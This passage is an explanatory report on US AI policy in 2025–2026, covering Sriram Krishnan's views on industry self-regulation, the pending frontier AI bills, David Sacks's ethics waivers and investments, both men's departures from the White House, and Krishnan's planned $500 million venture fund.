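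Krishnan preferred to let the industry set common standards. He supported a proposal by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, for a self-regulatory organization of the most important AI developers. Quinn described the idea as a US-led global watchdog that would review models for about 30 days. He said that Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had endorsed it.

Krishnan thought Quinn had misread the proposal. He compared the proposed body to the Motion Picture Association of America, the film studios' organization, which set up a ratings system so that the government would not have to judge every movie. He argued that AI companies are best placed to check the few models with advanced hacking or biological abilities because they have most of the talent and computing power. He called the idea "a wonderful proposal" and wanted AI companies in Britain and the rest of Europe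 to be involved.

He is probably right that the companies know most about their own models, but film ratings are a poor comparison. When the MPAA rates a violent film too mildly, the harm falls mainly on people who chose to see it, whereas a dangerous model cleared by an industry body may harm people who never used it, such as the customers of a hospital or a power company. The body's members would also be judging products they were racing one another to sell.

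Finance may offer a better comparison. American stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and has to approve most of its rules. An AI body with the same structure could use the industry's expertise while answering to the government, but it would need a regulator to supervise it, and Krishnan did not want one.

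Krishnan firmly opposed an international regulator. President Xi Jinping of China had called for international cooperation on AI rules, but Krishnan said it would be a mistake to hand America's lead to "a bunch of bureaucrats" who did not have the country's interests at heart. He expected the result to resemble the cookie banners that European privacy rules have brought to websites.

This agrees with the plan, in which the White House complained that international bodies had too often promoted burdensome regulation or come under the influence of Chinese companies. But it told American diplomats to use those bodies to argue for rules that favor innovation, and did not recommend leaving them. Krishnan's objection also does little about models that Chinese companies publish. An American industry body could not review those before release, and neither could the NSA under a voluntary framework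 for cooperative developers.

### Bills that would create a regulator

By autumn, members of Congress were moving toward the kind of agency that Krishnan had said would never exist under Trump. According to Ripon Advance, the FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte introduced it in July, relied on independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that varied by developer size. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted the government to have the power to stop a release. Their draft would also have given AI companies a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

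Interest in the subject was bipartisan. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had by then introduced dozens of AI bills.

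The three frontier bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared on December 4 go beyond the power to block models. All of them would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, but they differ in how much they would require:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from the California Democrat Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
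- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Schiff's bill comes closest to an FDA for AI, because a developer would need government approval before every covered release. The other two would give companies more room to proceed with a release unless officials intervened. All three would give the government a legal basis for the kind of decision it improvised in June.

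None of the bills is law. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, so supporters will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. The bills would then need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

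## Krishnan's work with David Sacks and both men's departures

Krishnan and David Sacks worked together on the administration's AI policy for about fourteen months, until Sacks gave up his White House post in March 2026. Krishnan left three months later. Both men came from venture capital, and critics objected that people who had invested in technology companies were shaping the rules for those companies. The evidence for this criticism is much stronger in Sacks's case than in Krishnan's.

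### How Sacks recruited Krishnan

Krishnan and Sacks had both spent time in the Twitter "war room" after Elon Musk's takeover. Sacks was more prominent. He had been chief operating officer of PayPal, according to Nover's *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar*, and had co-founded an investment firm, Craft Ventures. Trump named him AI and crypto czar on December 5, 2024, and announced Krishnan's appointment 17 days later.

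Krishnan has said that Sacks recruited him, but neither man seems to have publicly described how. Krishnan was already leaving his firm, so Sacks did not have to persuade him to leave it. If Sacks approached him only after getting his own appointment, the recruitment took less than three weeks.

### A half-time czar and a full-time adviser

Sacks never meant to work for the government full time. His role became smaller than first planned because he did not want to sell his stake in Craft or become a full-time employee, according to press reports cited in a May 2025 letter to the federal ethics office that the Senate Banking Committee has published. He wrote on X that he would spend half his time in Washington "guiding policy" and half in Silicon Valley "staying on the cutting edge".

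He therefore served as a special government employee, a status for temporary staff who may work up to 130 days a year. That is about half of all weekdays, which matched his plan almost exactly.

By September 2025, some senators suspected that Sacks had exceeded the limit on how many days he could work. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025), they asked him how many days he had worked. About 170 weekdays had passed since the inauguration, so exceeding the limit would have meant working more than three out of every four. That is conceivable given how visible he was, but the senators had no count of their own, and no full count seems to have been published since.

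Krishnan probably worked full time. He joked on Law Disrupted that he was "no longer living off your taxpayer money", which implies that he drew a salary, while Sacks took none. Full-time officials usually end up with most of the routine work. According to Wikipedia's article on Krishnan, Trump said in December 2025 that "without him, things on AI would not function well" and called him the leading figure behind an executive order on AI, presumably the one against state AI laws.

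Presidents are generous at ceremonies, and Trump's remark doesn't say what Krishnan did all day. Until August 2025, much of the daily work on AI documents went through Dean Ball, the plan's main drafter. Krishnan may have taken over some of that when Ball left, but nobody has described the handover. The evidence for each man's tasks is uneven:

| Work | Evidence for Sacks | Evidence for Krishnan |
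|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | Trump made him one of three responsible officials, and the plan lists him as an author | The Revolving Door Project says he was involved in the drafting |
| Order on "woke AI" | Unnamed sources called him an architect of it | The same sources named him too |
| Order against state AI laws | He reportedly took the idea to Trump himself, and the order gave his post several tasks | He said he helped develop it |
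| Persuading Congress to override state laws | Axios reports that he worked on this | Axios reports the same of him |
| Dealings with other governments | He publicly defended chip sales to China | He went to the summits in Paris and New Delhi and explained the Emirati chip deal in interviews |
| Cryptocurrency | It was half of his title | None documented |
| Model-testing agreements of May 2026 | None documented, and he had left his post | PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, puts him on the team that helped |

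Sacks had better access to Trump than Krishnan did. When Trump signed the Genius Act, a cryptocurrency law, in the summer of 2025, he turned to Sacks to explain why the industry needed light regulation, according to *What does Trump's AI czar want?* (2025). Sacks was beside him again in December when he signed the order against state AI laws. Krishnan had some access too. He told Quinn that the job had given him "a front row seat in the Oval, in the Situation Room".

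The best evidence of a division of labor is a statement Sacks made when Krishnan announced his departure. He praised Krishnan's work on "policy initiatives and international diplomacy", according to The Next Web. Krishnan's travels readily confirm the diplomacy, but "policy initiatives" could mean almost anything the two men worked on.

Krishnan very likely did more of the everyday work than Sacks, because he was there more. It is much less certain that he did most of it, since Ball, Kratsios's staff and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council were also working on AI.

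### Speaking with one voice

Sacks used the slogan "Let Silicon Valley cook" before Krishnan did. Krishnan credited him with it on Law Disrupted, and the Revolving Door Project notes that Krishnan had also quoted Sacks's "let them cook" while in office. When Quinn asked about the controls on Anthropic's models, Krishnan again pointed to what Sacks had said rather than give his own account, although neither man still worked at the White House.

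There is no public record of a disagreement between Krishnan and Sacks. They came closest over chip sales to China, which Krishnan defended in September 2025. In December, Sacks admitted that Beijing was rejecting the sales, but he was responding to news that Krishnan did not have in September.

Sacks had picked Krishnan, and both had spent years investing in startups, so their agreement is not surprising. It probably made them more effective, because officials would have struggled to set them against each other. It also meant that Trump's two best-known AI advisers were unlikely to notice what the other had missed.

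### Sacks's investments and waivers

Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that could affect their own finances. An official with a conflict can stay out of the matter, sell the investment, or get a waiver if the government concludes that the interest is too small to influence the official's work. Sacks sold some investments and got waivers for others.

Sacks sold his cryptocurrency first. Weiss (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks. The two had owned Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana, and Sacks held shares in the trading companies Coinbase and Robinhood.

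On March 5, 2025, White House counsel David Warrington waived any conflict of interest Sacks might still have on "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to a memo quoted by The Lever. The waiver let Sacks work on rules for the whole industry but did not cover decisions about a single company. The Lever pointed out that Trump had fired the head of the federal ethics office a month earlier.

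A separate waiver covered Sacks's AI investments. He sold his stakes in Amazon, Meta and Musk's xAI, but he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025). Craft's investments include the weapons maker Anduril and the AI coding startup Replit, the Revolving Door Project notes in its profile of Sacks.

The number 400 is hard to interpret, though it sounds damning, because nearly every software startup had some tie to AI by 2025 and a fund may own very little of each company. The value of the stakes is what matters, and it is not public. The New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) found that Sacks's filings give no values for his remaining stakes in crypto and AI companies. They also don't say when he sold the others, so outsiders can't tell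 whether he profited from his time in government.

Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked a rigorous, objective analysis. Sacks dismissed the Times investigation as an "anti-truth" hit job, according to a profile on LexisNexis. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Marc Benioff of Salesforce both praised Sacks publicly after the article appeared. Their support shows that he was well liked in the industry, but it does little to rebut the charge that he favored it.

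White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Times that Sacks had addressed his potential conflicts, and she called his insights "an invaluable asset" for Trump's agenda. *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* quotes a source close to Sacks who said that he had begun selling his interests in about 90 venture funds and that Craft had to clear every AI and crypto deal with White House ethics staff.

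These constraints and the sale of $85 million in crypto are significant, but they mostly guard against Sacks doing a favor for a particular company. An investor with stakes in hundreds of technology companies has less to gain from such a favor than from a policy that helps all of them, such as cheaper power for data centers or fewer state regulations. The waivers let him work on that kind of policy.

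The most convincing defense of the waivers is that the government needs people who understand the industry, and few of them would give up everything they own for a temporary job. Congress allowed waivers for this reason. The White House could have accepted this argument and still published the value of the stakes.

### Krishnan's finances

Far less is public about Krishnan. There is no known ethics waiver, list of divestments or financial disclosure form in his name. The Revolving Door Project's profile of him lists no waiver, though the group has good reason to mention one.

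This absence doesn't show whether he had conflicts or hid them. Agencies release many disclosure forms only on request, and an official who has sold the relevant investments doesn't need a waiver. Venture capitalists often keep a share of their old funds' profits after leaving a firm, but it is not public whether Krishnan did so at Andreessen Horowitz.

The Revolving Door Project focuses on Krishnan's former employer instead. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, each gave $2.5 million to a group supporting Trump's 2024 campaign and $12.5 million to Fairshake, a political fund for the crypto industry. Bloomberg had reported that the firm's influence on AI policy was growing, and The Next Web wrote that Krishnan's exit raised questions about that influence.

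The firm got much of what it wanted from the administration, including opposition to state AI laws. But it had donors and lobbyists to argue for these policies, and Krishnan may have agreed with them before he worked there. Nobody has shown that he made any particular decision to benefit the firm or himself.

The White House has not publicly addressed Krishnan's investments, perhaps because few people asked about them. When he resigned, it called him "a critical asset" and praised him for leaving behind an "immensely successful private sector career", but it did not say which investments he had kept.

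### Sacks leaves in March

Sacks gave up the czar's job in March 2026 but remained chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Axios wrote that he left to join the council, but the LexisNexis profile, written while he was still czar, already describes him as its chair.

Sacks said that his time as a special government employee was over, and AI Directory, a website that lists AI products, attributes this to the 130-day limit. The limit had been an issue for him for months, but it applies to each year separately. He left after about fourteen months, when he should have had most of his second year's days left. Either officials counted his days differently, or he had further reasons for leaving.

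In June, news reports on Krishnan's resignation still called Sacks the White House AI czar. Axios described Sacks that month as "stepping back from day-to-day involvement", which does not rule out continued contact with the president.

### Krishnan leaves in June

Krishnan announced his own departure on X on June 6. He wrote that he would leave at the end of the month, take a break and then work on "some of the large challenges facing America on AI", but he gave no reason for leaving. He thanked Sacks and said of Trump, "Without his leadership, we would not be leading in the AI race", according to *White House AI Adviser Krishnan to Step Down* (2026).

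Several explanations are possible, and none has much behind it:

- **A new venture.** The Washington Post, as The Next Web relays it, reported that he planned to start an outside institution to keep influencing AI policy. This fits his post, but it says more about where he was going than about why he left in June.
- **Sacks's exit.** Krishnan had lost the colleague who brought him in, and with him the easiest route to Trump. Nobody close to either man has said that this was the reason.
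- **A quarrel over policy.** The administration was moving toward closer control of AI models, and the Reuters report in the South China Morning Post noted that Trump was considering government stakes in AI companies. Krishnan might have disliked both. But in July, when he was free to complain, he defended the administration's record on AI models at length.

The fight over Anthropic cannot have caused Krishnan's departure, because the government imposed its controls six days after he announced he was leaving. His departure may need no special explanation, since he had spent about seventeen months in a demanding job, and people who come to the White House from business rarely stay for a full term.

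### Who took over

When Krishnan resigned, the White House did not name a successor or say how it would divide up his responsibilities (Ramesh, 2026, *Sriram Krishnan leaving White House AI advisory post*).

Axios described Baasch as "carrying the torch" for Sacks and Krishnan inside the White House. His *Public Financial Disclosure Report (OGE Form 278e)* (2026) lists his title as deputy assistant to the president for economic policy. He was promoted to that position in January 2026, before either man left, so the promotion was not meant to replace them.

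Baasch's background is quite different from theirs. According to ProPublica's *Ryan Baasch*, he came from the Texas attorney general's office, where he had been chief of consumer protection. State attorneys general enforce the kind of laws that preemption would override, so his support for it is unexpected, though perhaps well informed.

Baasch inherited the agenda without the influence, which by June was moving to more senior people, according to Axios. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had earlier fallen out of favor for going off message on television and being unsure what his department oversaw. The controls he imposed on Anthropic restored his standing. "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem," a senior official told Axios. Within days he was leading talks at a G7 summit about access to advanced models.

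Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had no direct responsibility for testing AI, but banks and infrastructure companies trusted him. His involvement annoyed Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who thought the Treasury was doing too much, while Bessent's allies thought Cairncross was not doing enough.

This left AI policy to Lutnick and Bessent, who didn't know the technology industry as intimately as Sacks and Krishnan did. But they ran departments with legal powers, while Sacks and Krishnan could only advise.

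It is less clear how much Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was involved. Axios wrote in June that she had not typically taken part in day-to-day AI policy. After she left the post in November, The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* called her the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for the past eight months, a period that began in about March, when Sacks left.

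Both accounts could be accurate if Wiles mostly decided who would handle what and left the details to others. Krishnan's words suggest that she had influence. When Quinn asked him whether the government could block a model, he quoted a post of hers about not "picking winners and losers". If The Information is right, Wiles filled the gap Sacks left, even though Krishnan still had more than three months to serve.

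On November 6, 2026, three days after the midterm elections, Trump announced that he was moving Wiles to a different role, according to *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role* (Phillips, 2026). Stephen Miller, best known for restricting immigration, replaced her as chief of staff (*Susie Wiles, First-Ever Female Chief of Staff at the White House*, Barmann, 2026). The Information described the White House as trying afterwards to fill a "void" on AI and cyber policy. As of early December, there is no sign that Trump has formally named anyone to either Sacks's job or Krishnan's.

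### The outside adviser and his fund

Sacks said Krishnan would remain an "outside adviser" to the administration, according to the Revolving Door Project. The phrase doesn't correspond to any known office. On Law Disrupted, Krishnan called himself a private citizen who no longer spoke for the administration, but he said he had many friends there and talked to them "all the time".

Krishnan revealed little about the institution he had promised. In mid-June, *Sriram Krishnan's next move fuels AI speculation* (Mullick, 2026) listed the theories going around, including a policy organization, a job at an AI company and a return to venture investing. Six weeks later, Quinn asked him what was next, and Krishnan said he would be "mysterious and vague". But he said he expected the next 18 months to two years to be critical and wanted to help with matters such as data centers and bringing production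 back to the United States.

In October the theory about venture investing turned out to be the best one. The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund* reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that he was raising money to invest in established AI companies rather than new ones. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *特朗普前AI顾问斯里拉姆・克里希南拟募集5亿美元AI风投基金* (2026) summarizes further details from the sources:

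- Krishnan would be the only general partner, the person who runs the fund and chooses its investments.
- The fund would back American companies, with priority for national security and cybersecurity.
- It would look for companies that could work closely with the government, as aerospace firms do with NASA.
- University endowments and other institutions might put up the money.

Five hundred million dollars is a lot for a first fund, though the fund would compete with much larger ones for shares in the same companies. The sources are anonymous, but there are three, and the plan fits what Krishnan said in July about continuing his work. The fund may be the "institution" he had in mind, and no separate policy organization has appeared.

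The question critics asked about Sacks applies even more strongly to the fund, because Krishnan would be investing in companies that depend on government business while informally advising the government on AI. The law limits how former officials may lobby their old colleagues, but it does not stop them from investing in an industry whose policy they helped make. A private citizen also does not have to disclose his holdings or ask for a waiver before advising a friend in the White House.

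Much depends on how often officials still call him, and he may have lost some of his contacts because of Miller's arrival. One of The Information's sources expected the fund to start investing by the end of 2026. As of early December, it does not seem to have made an investment or launched publicly.
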